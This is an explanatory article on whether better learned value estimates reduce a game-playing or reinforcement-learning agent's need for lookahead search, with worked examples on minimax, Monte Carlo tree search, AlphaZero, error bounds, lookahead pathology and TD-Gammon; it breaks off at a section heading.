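# Whether better learned value estimates reduce an agent's need for planning and lookahead

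## Value estimates, policies and lookahead search

A computer program can choose an action by searching or by consulting a function it learned beforehand. When it searches, it works through possible futures at the moment of choice, such as a move, the opponent's likely reply and the move after that. The learned function, now usually a neural network, rates the situation or names a good action. Most of the famous game programs do both. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes a design with one search function and one evaluation function that dates from the earliest days of computer chess and that Deep Blue still followed when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, paired a newer kind of search with evaluations that neural networks had learned. As the learned part improves, it becomes less clear what the search adds, and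 according to one argument its contribution should shrink.

Most of the terms used in this question come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions.

### States, actions and values

François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard framework. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a board position or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, which is a number, and enters a new state. The agent's *policy* maps each state to one action, or to a probability for each possible action. The aim is a large total reward over time. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by three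 steps counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73.

The *state value* V(s) is the total that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the second, and E is the average over randomness in the policy and the environment. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The *greedy choice* is the action with the highest Q. If the Q values are those of the best possible policy, the greedy choice is optimal. In practice the agent has only a value estimate, a learned prediction of V or Q, which contains errors.

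Board games allow a simpler version. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) uses a single reward at the end of the game and no discount. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value of a position is the chance of winning from it. Since a move in chess or Go leads to exactly one new position, the Q of the move equals the V of that position.

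This example uses an invented game small enough to work through by hand. The agent has two moves, a and b, which lead to positions A and B. The opponent has two replies to each, and the agent then has two moves again, so there are eight positions three moves ahead. All values are the agent's chance of winning.

| Agent's move | Network's estimate | Opponent's reply leads to | Agent can then reach positions worth |
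|---|---|---|---|
| a, to position A | 0.60 | A1 | 0.60 or 0.30 |
| | | A2 | 0.70 or 0.65 |
| b, to position B | 0.62 | B1 | 0.90 or 0.40 |
| | | B2 | 0.55 or 0.20 |

Suppose the values in the last column are correct. An agent that looks only one move ahead doesn't reach them. It evaluates A at 0.60 and B at 0.62, so it plays b. This takes one network evaluation per legal move and is a form of *searchless play*, which means play from the network alone. In the other form, the agent reads its move directly from a policy network.

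### Minimax

A three-move lookahead starts at the far end of the tree and works back. At A1 the agent is to move and would take the position worth 0.60, so A1 is worth 0.60. By the same reasoning, A2 is worth 0.70. The opponent chooses between A1 and A2 and would pick the one worse for the agent, so A is worth 0.60. Similarly, B1 is worth 0.90 and B2 is worth 0.55, so B is worth 0.55. The right move is therefore a. The network's estimate for B was 0.07 too high, which was enough to reverse the choice because the two moves differ by only 0.05.

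This procedure, which takes the maximum value at the agent's turns and the minimum at the opponent's, is called *minimax*. The positions where the tree stops are its leaves. If the leaves are finished games, the rules determine their values. Otherwise the program needs an evaluation function to estimate their values. In *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018) credit Claude Shannon with formally proposing this method in 1950, using chess as his example. They also cite the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess players at every level think in roughly this way, but that stronger players were better at evaluating positions and deciding which lines to extend.

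The number of positions multiplies with each further move, so search programs need to leave many branches out. *Alpha-beta search* skips those that provably cannot affect the choice of move. In the example, suppose the program has already valued move a at 0.60, then looks at B2 first and finds 0.55. The opponent can hold the agent to 0.55 after b, so b cannot beat a whatever B1 is worth, and the program skips B1. Had it looked at B1 first, it would have saved nothing, which is why conventional chess programs put so much effort into the order in which they examine moves. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports that Deep Blue searched up to 330 million positions per second.

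A deeper tree usually gives better play, but Schmid adds that this is not guaranteed when the leaf values are approximate. In the example, if the network gives 0.65 to the leaf below B2 that is worth 0.55, then B2 and B both seem to be worth 0.65. The three-move search then plays b, the same mistake as the one-move search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Fixed-depth minimax searches every line of play to the same depth, except for lines it can prune. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree unevenly, through repeated *simulations*. Each simulation runs from the current position to a new leaf, and the number of simulations is the usual measure of the search budget. In the basic form that Anthony and colleagues describe, each move in the tree stores the number of simulations that have passed through it and the sum of their results.

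One simulation has four steps. The first is *selection*. Suppose that ten simulations have already started from the root of the example, four through move a with an average result of 0.58 and six through move b with an average of 0.61. The program gives each move the score

average result + c √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the position, n the number of those that went on through this move, and c a constant that sets the weight of exploration. With c = 0.5, move a scores 0.96 and move b scores 0.92. The simulation goes through a, in spite of its lower average, because the program has tried it less often. At A the opponent is to move, so the same rule runs with the values reversed; say that it leads to A1.

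The simulation takes a move from A1 to a position that is not yet in the tree, and the program adds that position in the *expansion* step. Suppose it is the position worth 0.60. The program obtains this value in the *evaluation* step and uses it to update the averages along the path back to the root in the *backup* step. Move a now has five visits, and its average rises from 0.58 to 0.584. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

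In the original method, the value in the evaluation step comes from a *rollout*, in which the program plays the game to its end with some fixed policy, often random moves, and records the result. One rollout provides very little information. Even 100 rollouts from a position where the agent wins 55% of the time leave a standard error of 0.05, as large as the difference between a and b, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 rollouts. Running more rollouts does not remove a second limitation, which is that they measure the chance of winning under the rollout policy, and this may differ a good deal from the chance under good play. Programs can also use rollouts without a tree, by playing out each candidate move many times and choosing the one with the best average result.

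AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses a neural network instead of rollouts to estimate the value of each new leaf (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The same network supplies a policy, and the selection step favours moves to which that policy gives a high probability. Anthony and colleagues similarly add a bonus to the score, w · p(a) / (n + 1), where p(a) is the network's probability for the move and w is a weight. The bonus shrinks as the visit count n grows, so later simulations depend less on the policy and more on the results of the search. This guidance makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta program, and lost none of their 100 games.

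Silver and colleagues suggest that MCTS suits neural networks because averaging lets the networks' occasional large errors cancel, whereas minimax passes the largest of them up to the root. In the earlier example, the overrated leaf's error of 0.10 reached the root undiminished under minimax. An equally weighted average of the four leaves below B would rise only from 0.51 to 0.54, still below the 0.56 for the leaves below A, so the choice would stay with a. Real MCTS averages are uneven, because visits concentrate on the better moves. Silver and colleagues also report no experiment that isolates the cancelling of errors.

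### Planning again after every action

Search needs a *model* that predicts which state follows an action. In a board game, the rules are the model. A robot needs a physical simulator or a learned model. It also has no short list of legal moves, because each motor can apply any force within a range. François-Lavet and colleagues note that tree lookahead does not extend to such continuous actions.

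One alternative is *model predictive control*. The program looks for a good sequence of actions over the next few steps, carries out only the first, observes the state that really results, and plans afresh. A program that plans three steps can score each candidate sequence by

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

where s₃ is the state that the model predicts at the end of the plan. The value estimate stands in for everything beyond that point, as a leaf value does in a game tree.

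Game programs also replan. After playing move a in the example, the agent searches again from the position after the opponent's reply. Mirrokni and colleagues point out that this reply may differ from the one the agent expected, because the opponent's search reaches beyond the agent's tree.

### Training a network on its own searches

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. For any position it returns a probability p(a) for each move and an expected result v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then plays against itself and runs an MCTS of 800 simulations at every move, with the current network as guide. For each position it keeps two things: the share π(a) of simulations that went through each move, and the final result z of the game. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

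(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large parameters

The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's policy towards the search's policy. The updated network then guides the next games.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.45 to move a and 0.55 to move b, and the search sends 600 simulations through a and 200 through b. The targets are then 0.75 and 0.25. The second term of the loss is 0.75 before training and would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the targets. After that training, the network favours a in this position before any search begins. Because the network uses the same parameters for every position, its probabilities for similar positions change too.

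Anthony and colleagues, who developed this kind of loop for the board game Hex, call it *expert iteration*, with the search as the expert and the network as the apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places it within an older family of methods that alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it. Expert iteration improves the policy by searching over several moves, whereas the simplest method would make a one-step greedy choice. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes search as concentrating computation on one state, while training carries the improvement over to later ones.

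Training a network to reproduce the output of a slower process is called *distillation*. *BRExIt* (2022), a work on expert iteration with models of the opponent, describes the apprentice as "a distillation of previous MCTS searches". Training such a network can involve an enormous amount of search. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, and across the three games it learned, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate self-play and 64 to train the networks. An experimenter who switches off the search and tests the bare network is therefore testing a network that already contains the results of past searches. Such a network is an *amortised policy*, which returns a move in one pass because the work of finding good moves took place during training.

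Distilling a search into a network preserves varying amounts of the search's playing strength. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on the moves chosen by a plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move on a 9×9 Hex board. After training on 400,000 positions, the network played without search and won 87 of 162 games against the MCTS. In earlier work by other researchers on Atari video games, the network fell well short of the search it imitated, even with 800,000 examples. The Hex search relied on random rollouts, which probably made it easier to match than a search guided by a good network. In the full training loop, the search also becomes harder to match, because each improvement to the network strengthens the search.

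### Elo ratings

The *gain from search* is the difference in performance between the same network with search and without it, at a stated search budget. In games researchers usually express such differences in Elo points, on a scale that chess organisations devised for human players. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. For a player rated D points above the opponent, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, a note from the international chess federation, gives the expected score as approximately

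E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the constant e in place of 10, which would make the second figure 0.73; this is probably a slip.)

The formula can also convert scores into rating points. When Anthony and colleagues doubled the number of simulations in their plain Hex search, it won 56% of games against the original, a gain of about 40 points. Guidance from the trained policy network raised the win rate to 97%, a gain of about 600 points, but halved the speed of the search. Points are harder to compare across different games. Silver and colleagues note that rating differences are smaller in chess than in Go or shogi because strong chess players draw so often.

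## Why better value estimates might make search unnecessary

Search is worth the extra computation because it corrects mistakes in the value estimates. In the invented two-move game, it changed the agent's choice from b to a because the network had overrated position B. If the network had returned the true values, the agent would have chosen a without search. The general argument against search is that as training removes errors from the estimates, search has fewer mistakes to correct, until the agent can do without it.

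### Exact values and small errors

V* denotes the state values under the best possible policy. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) restates the standard result that a policy is optimal exactly when it makes the one-step greedy choice on V*. That choice maximises r + γV*(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Because V*(s′) already includes the consequences of best play from the next state onwards, a deeper search would produce the same values for each action using more computation.

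Learned values contain errors, and how much error the greedy choice can tolerate depends on the state's *action gap*, the difference in true value between its best and second-best actions. Suppose that every estimated Q lies within e of the true one. At worst, the estimate for the best action is e too low and the estimate for a rival is e too high, so the rival's estimate can be higher only if their true values are within 2e of each other. The greedy choice is therefore right wherever the action gap exceeds 2e. In the two-move game, the largest error was 0.07, which was too large for the gap of 0.05. Keeping every error below 0.025 would have guaranteed the right move.

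Better estimates shrink the set of states in which search can help. They also make the remaining mistakes less serious. If every estimate is within e of the true value, an agent that picks the wrong one of two actions loses at most 2e in value. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the same tradeoff, in which a smaller gap between two actions' values makes the agent more likely to confuse them but reduces the loss when it does. According to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), noise does the most harm where the gap is about as large as the noise.

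If the share of states with a gap below t is proportional to t, halving the error e halves both the number of vulnerable states and the largest loss that a mistake in one of them can cause, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a quarter. If the share grows as t^α, the limit falls as e^(1+α). *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) proves a rate of this type, with the exponent 1 + α/p, where p depends on how one averages the errors. It also gives a one-step problem in which the loss falls at exactly that rate.

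Board games don't fit this picture well. With perfect play every chess position is won, drawn or lost, so the true gap between the best move and another move is either zero or large. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) used deep searches by the chess program Stockfish to estimate how often a move other than the best one reverses the result. In 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the other moves did. Gaps this large would keep small errors from changing which move a player chooses, but the errors are often large too, and an evaluation that is good on average can still completely misjudge a particular position. Stockfish's evaluations without lookahead overlapped considerably between winning and losing positions, especially in positions that arose from strong play.

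Training can also widen the gaps between learned action values instead of reducing their error. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents learning rules that do this without changing which policy is optimal, and reports that greedy play performs much better as a result.

### Training until search changes nothing

Programs such as AlphaZero learn good value estimates by training on the results of search. In an idealised form, this process ends with estimates that make search unnecessary.

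Efroni and colleagues describe the idealised form. The program starts with some policy and calculates its values exactly. It then finds the policy that an h-step search would follow with those values, calculates the values of this new policy, and repeats the cycle until the values stop changing. No round makes the policy worse. When the cycle stops, the values satisfy

V(s) = max over actions of [r + γV(s′)]

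for every state, where V(s′) is averaged over possible next states if the outcome is random. This is the *Bellman equation*, and with discounting V* is its only solution. The one-step greedy choice is then optimal, and the agent can discard the search that produced it.

AlphaZero's training has a similar fixed point. Once the search distributes its simulations in proportion to the network's probabilities, the policy term of the loss no longer changes the network. This condition is weaker, however, because a search of 800 simulations can match the network's probabilities in a position where both are wrong, while a search of 80,000 might find the better move.

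The choice of training target also matters. Calculating a policy's values exactly usually takes too much computation, so a program may add up the rewards over m steps and use its old value estimate for everything after that. Efroni and colleagues proved that each round can then multiply the largest error by up to γ^m + γ^h, where γ is the discount factor and h is the search depth. With γ = 0.97, m = 1 and h = 5, this factor is 1.83, so the error can grow. If the program instead uses the values its search has already calculated for the positions one step ahead, the factor is γ^h, or 0.86. In their tests on a small grid world, the first method still converged but took up to ten times as many calls to the simulator. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, could have gained from the second method, since it did not train on the values from its tree.

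### A bound on the loss from limited lookahead

A standard calculation compares the benefit of better values with that of deeper search. Let e now be the largest error in the state values V over all states, and suppose the agent has a perfect model, looks h steps ahead and replans after every action.

Efroni and colleagues explain that an h-step greedy choice on V is the same as a one-step greedy choice on improved values, obtained by applying one-step lookahead to V in every state h − 1 times. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, because it discounts the old estimates by γ and taking a maximum cannot increase the largest error. If V's largest error is e, the largest error in the improved values is therefore at most γ^(h−1)e.

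The agent's final comparison multiplies the error by γ once more, so its Q values are off by at most γ^h e. By the action-gap argument, one choice then costs at most 2γ^h e. The agent may lose this much at every step, with later losses discounted, which gives

loss ≤ 2γ^h e (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γ^h e / (1 − γ)

For h = 1 this is the bound that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a work on planning for simulated robots, quotes from earlier research. With γ = 0.99 it takes these values:

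| Steps of lookahead | Bound when e = 0.01 | Bound when e = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 0.90 |
| 70 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Ten steps of lookahead lower the bound by less than a tenth. Halving the error in the value estimates halves the bound, while lookahead alone needs about 70 steps to do the same. With two actions per state, a complete tree of that depth has more than 10²¹ leaves. Lookahead helps more when the agent discounts the future heavily. At γ = 0.9, seven extra steps are enough to halve the bound. These figures compare guarantees, but experiments with Hex and four-in-a-row have measured the trade-off between training and search in actual play.

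The bound also limits the gain from search. No search can do better than optimal play, so search can add only what the one-step player loses, which is at most 2γe/(1 − γ). As e approaches zero, the gain must also approach zero. It need not shrink steadily, because a moderately better network may improve the searching player more than the searchless one.

The calculation takes the largest error over all states and assumes the worst case, in which the agent incurs that error at every step. Training mostly reduces the average error, and one badly misjudged position is enough to keep e high. Whether the bounds of 1.98 and 1.81 are useful also depends on the scale of the values. If values are chances of winning, no loss can exceed 1, so both bounds are useless. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, total reward can reach 100, and a loss of 1.98 is about 2% of that.

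Part of the bound's pessimism comes from replanning. An agent that replans may take the first step of one attractive plan after another and finish none of them. If it carried out each ten-step plan in full, it would risk one bad choice every ten steps, and the bound would be 2γ^h e/(1 − γ^h), or 0.19 instead of 1.81. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound with this denominator and adds a term for errors in the model. That term grows with depth because a planner feeds each predicted state into the next prediction. With a learned model, more lookahead can therefore make the guarantee worse. In practice, replanning is usually sensible because it lets the agent respond to events the model didn't predict.

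Board games are usually modeled without discounting, so γ equals 1, the denominator is zero, and the bound guarantees nothing. A fixed episode length restores a guarantee. In *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019), an episode lasts H steps and the program updates its values once for every h steps, with an error of at most ε in each update. The loss with h-step lookahead is then at most (2H/h)ε. For a 100-step episode, this is 200ε with one-step lookahead and 20ε with ten-step lookahead, a far larger benefit from depth than in the table. The conclusion that accuracy matters more than depth therefore depends on the assumptions about how errors arise and accumulate.

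### When deeper search chooses worse

In all these bounds with a perfect model, searching deeper never weakens the guarantee, but it can make the actual decisions worse. Researchers call this effect *lookahead pathology*. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau recalled that almost everyone had believed that deeper search improves decisions in general, and pointed to an infinite class of game trees that contradicts this belief.

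A small calculation shows how lookahead can increase errors. Suppose an evaluation function mistakes a won position for a lost one, or the reverse, one time in ten, independently for each position. The agent has two moves, both of which lose. If it evaluates the current position directly, it makes a mistake with probability 0.10. If it looks one move further and takes the maximum, it makes a mistake whenever either new position looks won, which has probability 0.19. At the opponent's turns, taking the minimum can likewise make a won position look lost. Positions with several winning moves are safer, because all of the winning moves would have to look lost, so the overall effect depends on how common each kind of position is. The calculation is consistent with the bound, which limits the size of the largest error but not how often errors occur.

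In most real games, neighbouring positions have similar values, and evaluations become more reliable as the end approaches. Both properties make pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, less likely. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a game program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program's decisions worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

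Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, nevertheless found situations of this kind in chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. As Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise that work, pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value and the evaluation function has few distinct levels. Bulitko et al. (2003), in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, showed that pathology also occurs in single-agent problems, even when the estimates of the remaining cost are never too high and are consistent from one state to the next.

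In their own experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan tested MCTS on artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. They varied the *critical rate*, the probability that a move other than a designated correct one turns a win into a loss. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran the search for 10 to 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse moves regardless of the number of moves per position, the exploration constant or the evaluation function. At 0.9, the effect appeared mainly when games had many moves per position and the search explored heavily. At 0.5, it was almost absent.

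They also proved that at a critical rate of 1, longer search can lead to worse decisions even if the value of every node is exactly right. An agent with exact values needs only to evaluate its legal moves once. A search that explores too much spreads its simulations evenly over the tree and averages the results. This obscures the difference between good and bad moves, because deep in the tree the proportion of won positions is nearly the same after either. The theorem requires an extreme exploration constant, about 330 for a search of 100 nodes, compared with 0.5 in the earlier worked example, but in the experiments longer search hurt decisions at much lower constants. When the values are nearly perfect, almost any change search makes to the agent's choice is for the worse, so a badly tuned search can have a negative gain.

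### What better values do for the search itself

The argument so far treats learned values as a substitute for search, but search also uses them. In the bound, halving e halves the possible loss at every depth, so a search that uses the better network improves too. The Hex search of Anthony and colleagues became much stronger when a trained policy guided it. If a better network adds as much strength to a player that searches as to one that doesn't, both improve and the gain from search stays the same.

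Schmid traces learned values from Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which improved its values through self-play, to TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned its values with a neural network. Both programs used these values inside a search. Better values made a given amount of search more effective, and the designers kept the search.

A more basic reply is that the error e never reaches zero, because a network has a fixed number of parameters and a game such as chess has vastly more positions than any network can store separately. Search does not share this limit. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a proof that the standard form of MCTS finds the best move given enough time, although another result shows that in the worst case this time grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Search has little to add if the network errs only where the action gap is tiny, but it may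 help a lot if the network misses a forced loss once in a hundred moves.

Errors also return when the agent meets states unlike those in its training data. For example, a drone that picks up a heavier load still has value estimates for the old weight. If it can measure the change and update its model, it can plan with the new model at once, but its stored policy will be wrong until someone retrains it. In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) counts this as an advantage of planning at the moment of action, provided the program identifies the changed system as it operates.

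### Lookahead as a Newton step

Bertsekas, who works on optimal control, goes further and argues that programs such as AlphaZero get their strength mainly from lookahead, and only secondarily from training. He bases this on Newton's method, which solves an equation by successive approximation. Each step replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the much simpler equation for the tangent. If the guess is close enough to the solution, the error after one step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it.

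In his account, the equation to solve is the Bellman equation and the guess is the value estimate. Choosing actions greedily with one step of lookahead on the estimate defines a policy. The value equation for this fixed policy is linear, and its graph is tangent to that of the Bellman equation at the estimate. Solving the linear equation gives the policy's true value. The agent does not need to solve it, because it obtains the corresponding result by following the policy.

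His simplest type of example is a system whose state is a single number x, which is small enough to calculate. At each step the agent chooses a control u and incurs a cost of x² + u², and x becomes x + u. The agent now aims to minimise total cost. The lowest possible total from x is 1.618x², and the agent's estimate has the form Kx². The table shows how much the cost of its policy exceeds the minimum, as a multiple of x².

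| Estimate K | Excess cost with one-step lookahead | Excess cost with two-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.0070 | 0.00015 |
| 1.809 (half the error of 2) | 0.0020 | 0.00004 |
| 1.618 (exact) | 0 | 0 |

An estimate that is too high by 0.382 leads to a policy only 0.007 worse than optimal. Halving the error reduces this loss more than threefold, while adding a second step of lookahead reduces it nearly fiftyfold. Extra depth therefore helps more here, the reverse of what the worst-case bound suggested. With an estimate of zero, the one-step agent does nothing and its loss grows without limit, but the two-step agent comes within about 3% of the optimum. The absolute gain from the second step still shrinks as the estimate improves, from 0.0068 to 0.0020 when the error is halved and to zero when the estimate is exact.

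In Bertsekas's general theory, longer lookahead widens the range of value estimates from which the Newton step works well. With finitely many states and actions and some discounting, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy no matter how poor the estimate is. This agrees with the action-gap argument, where γ is the discount factor, h is the lookahead length and e is the error in the estimate, because γ^h e falls below half the smallest positive gap if either h is large enough or e is small enough.

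His evidence from games is that AlphaZero plays much better with search than with its network alone. He attributes the network's weakness to approximation errors "inherent in off-line neural network training", which the search corrects. He cites no experiment that measures the separate contributions of the network's training and the search, which are hard to isolate because the search uses the trained network at every node.

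The Newton step in Bertsekas's argument is the one-step greedy choice, which a player already makes by evaluating every legal move once. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), only the final greedy step is a Newton step, and the deeper levels help by shrinking the error by a factor of γ each. Bertsekas's argument is therefore a good reason to choose moves by comparing values instead of reading them from a policy network, but a weaker reason to search a deep tree. Newton's method also needs a suitable starting point. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that no general rule exists for choosing one, and that the known conditions cannot be checked directly in decision problems of this kind.

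### Direct and amortised optimisation

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge describes the same contrast more generally. *Direct optimisation* works out a good answer when a situation arises, as MCTS does. *Amortised optimisation* uses solved examples to learn a mapping from situations to answers, such as an amortised policy. "Amortised" refers to spreading the work of learning over many later uses.

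Millidge argues that direct and amortised optimisers respond differently to more computing power. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortised one finds the best summary of its data, which may not contain that solution. An amortised optimiser's performance in new situations depends on how well its network generalises, and Millidge doubts that current networks can generalise arbitrarily far from their training data. In his example, a chess program that uses MCTS needs only the rules and a very large amount of computation, whereas an amortised player would have to see millions of games. Although he says he is highly uncertain, he still expects advanced AI systems to be mainly amortised, with some direct optimisation added, because amortisation needs so much less computation.

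One objection from readers of the essay was that the contrast in the limit assumes a fixed dataset. If the additional computation is used to generate new experience, the data can eventually include the solutions a direct optimiser would find, and the difference shrinks. This objection is stronger for AlphaZero, whose training examples come from its own searches and improve as the network does, than for settings where nobody can generate the relevant situations in advance.

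Another reader questioned the assumption that direct optimisation needs an explicit loop or tree. Nobody knows which computations a large network can carry out in a single pass, so a network trained to return answers directly might perform something like a search internally. If so, switching off the external search would not remove all lookahead. Participants also briefly discussed how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between the two methods, but they didn't arrive at a good model.

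### Habit and planning in animals

Neuroscientists have studied a similar division in animals. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and tests whether the rat still presses when no food arrives. Rats with moderate training press much less, as if they had taken the changed outcome into account, but rats with very long training often keep pressing out of habit.

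*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan, 2005) proposes a computational model that reproduces this pattern with two controllers. One searches a tree of predicted outcomes, and the other stores a learned value for each action. Each controller tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the animal acts on the more certain estimates.

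Early in training, the tree controller has the advantage because it can combine a few observations into predictions about whole sequences of actions, while the stored values need many repetitions to become accurate. With enough practice, the stored values become less uncertain than the tree search's estimates, which keep some error because the brain can search only approximately, and habit then controls behavior. If the food loses its appeal, the stored value of pressing the lever stays high until the animal experiences the consequences again.

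This is close to the argument that, with practice in a stable environment, stored values take over from planning in artificial agents. The takeover depends on Daw, Niv and Dayan's assumption that some error remains in the tree search. In their account, a planner with a perfect model and unlimited time would never lose control. The overtrained rat is also an example of how an amortised policy can fail when the environment changes. Millidge similarly summarises the research on humans as showing that people act mostly from habit in familiar tasks or under mental load, and can plan when a problem is new and they have the energy to concentrate.

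### Four meanings of reliance on search

People who claim that better values reduce reliance on search may mean any of four things, and one improvement in a network can affect them differently. Take an invented program before and after additional training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating without search | 1500 | 2200 |
| Elo rating with 800 simulations per move | 2000 | 2900 |
| Gain from search | 500 | 700 |
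| Simulations needed to reach a rating of 2000 | 800 | 0 |

The program's playing strength without search has risen by 700 points. If relying on search means playing badly without it, the program now relies on search less. The action-gap argument directly supports the prediction that this kind of reliance will fall as value estimates improve, because smaller errors leave fewer states in which the greedy choice can be wrong.

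The *gain from search* has risen too, from 500 points to 700, because the better network also guides the search better. By this measure, the program relies on search more than before. In theory, the gain must vanish when the values become exact, but it can rise or fall before then. Whether reliance on search appears to grow can also depend on the number of simulations and on the scale, since a difference in Elo points is not a difference in the chance of winning.

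The *search required for a fixed standard* has dropped from 800 simulations to none. This is most likely what an engineer means by the need for search when they want a program of a given strength to run on a phone. The gain from search can grow even as this requirement falls, because a designer who wants the strongest possible player will still use all 800 simulations.

The best division of a compute budget between training and search, which the table does not show, depends on how much strength the same computation would have added if spent on search, and on how often the program will play. Suppose the additional training took as much compute as a billion network evaluations, and a search uses 800 evaluations per move. The training then took as much compute as searching 1.25 million moves. For a program that will play one match, searching longer may take less compute than the additional training.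 For one that will play millions of games, the training compute per move becomes negligible, so a stored policy is attractive even if search would improve each decision.

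## Backgammon: rollouts added to weak and strong players

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that came close to the best human players with very little lookahead. Its value network was the first well-documented one strong enough to raise the question of what search still adds. Tesauro and Gregory Galperin of MIT then measured how much search improved TD-Gammon and several weaker players.

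In backgammon, two players roll two dice to move fifteen checkers each around a track in opposite directions. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. Landing on a single opposing checker sends it back to the start. A win normally scores one point, or two if the loser has taken no checkers off, and occasionally three. The value of a position is the number of points a player can expect to win from it.

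### How TD-Gammon learned

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a network that estimates how likely each side is to win a normal or a double game. The program converts these estimates into an expected score. In its basic form it plays without search, evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the move with the highest score.

During training, the network chose the moves for both sides. After each move, the learning rule shifted the network's estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, or towards the actual result if the game had ended. This method is called *temporal-difference learning*, the "TD" in TD-Gammon. The first games, played with random parameters, could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's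 earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, and the resulting TD-Gammon was far stronger than any previous program.

TD-Gammon's value estimates were still often wrong by 0.1 points or more, although competing moves frequently differ by only about 0.01. By the action-gap argument, errors of 0.1 guarantee the right choice only where the best move leads by more than 0.2. Tesauro explains that the network can still choose well because its errors are similar for all the candidate moves, which lead to similar positions. If two moves are worth 0.30 and 0.29 and the network rates them at 0.40 and 0.39, it still picks the right one. The choice of move therefore depends on the error in the difference between two values, which can be much smaller than the error in either value.

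### What dice do to search and to learning

Two dice have 21 distinct rolls, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves on average. A program that looks one turn further ahead must therefore consider about 400 new positions for every position it already has, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Looking two turns beyond each of 20 candidate moves produces about 3.5 million positions.

Dice also make pruning harder, because a position's value before the roll is an average over all 21 rolls, so one bad roll does not rule out a move. Hauk's *Search in Trees with Chance Nodes* (2004) tested Star2, a method that stops examining rolls once the remaining ones cannot change the decision. On 500 positions, Star2 reduced the average time for a full search two turns ahead from 315 seconds to 21, which Hauk still considered too slow for tournaments.

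Dice probably make learning easier. Tesauro points out that moving a checker slightly usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, so the network has a smooth function to learn. In chess, with perfect play, a small change can turn a win into a loss. Dice also vary the training games, whereas a program that learns a game without chance by self-play may see only a narrow range of positions. Tesauro offers these explanations without an experiment that separates them. If he is right, backgammon favours stored values over deep search more than chess or Go does.

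### Adding one turn of lookahead

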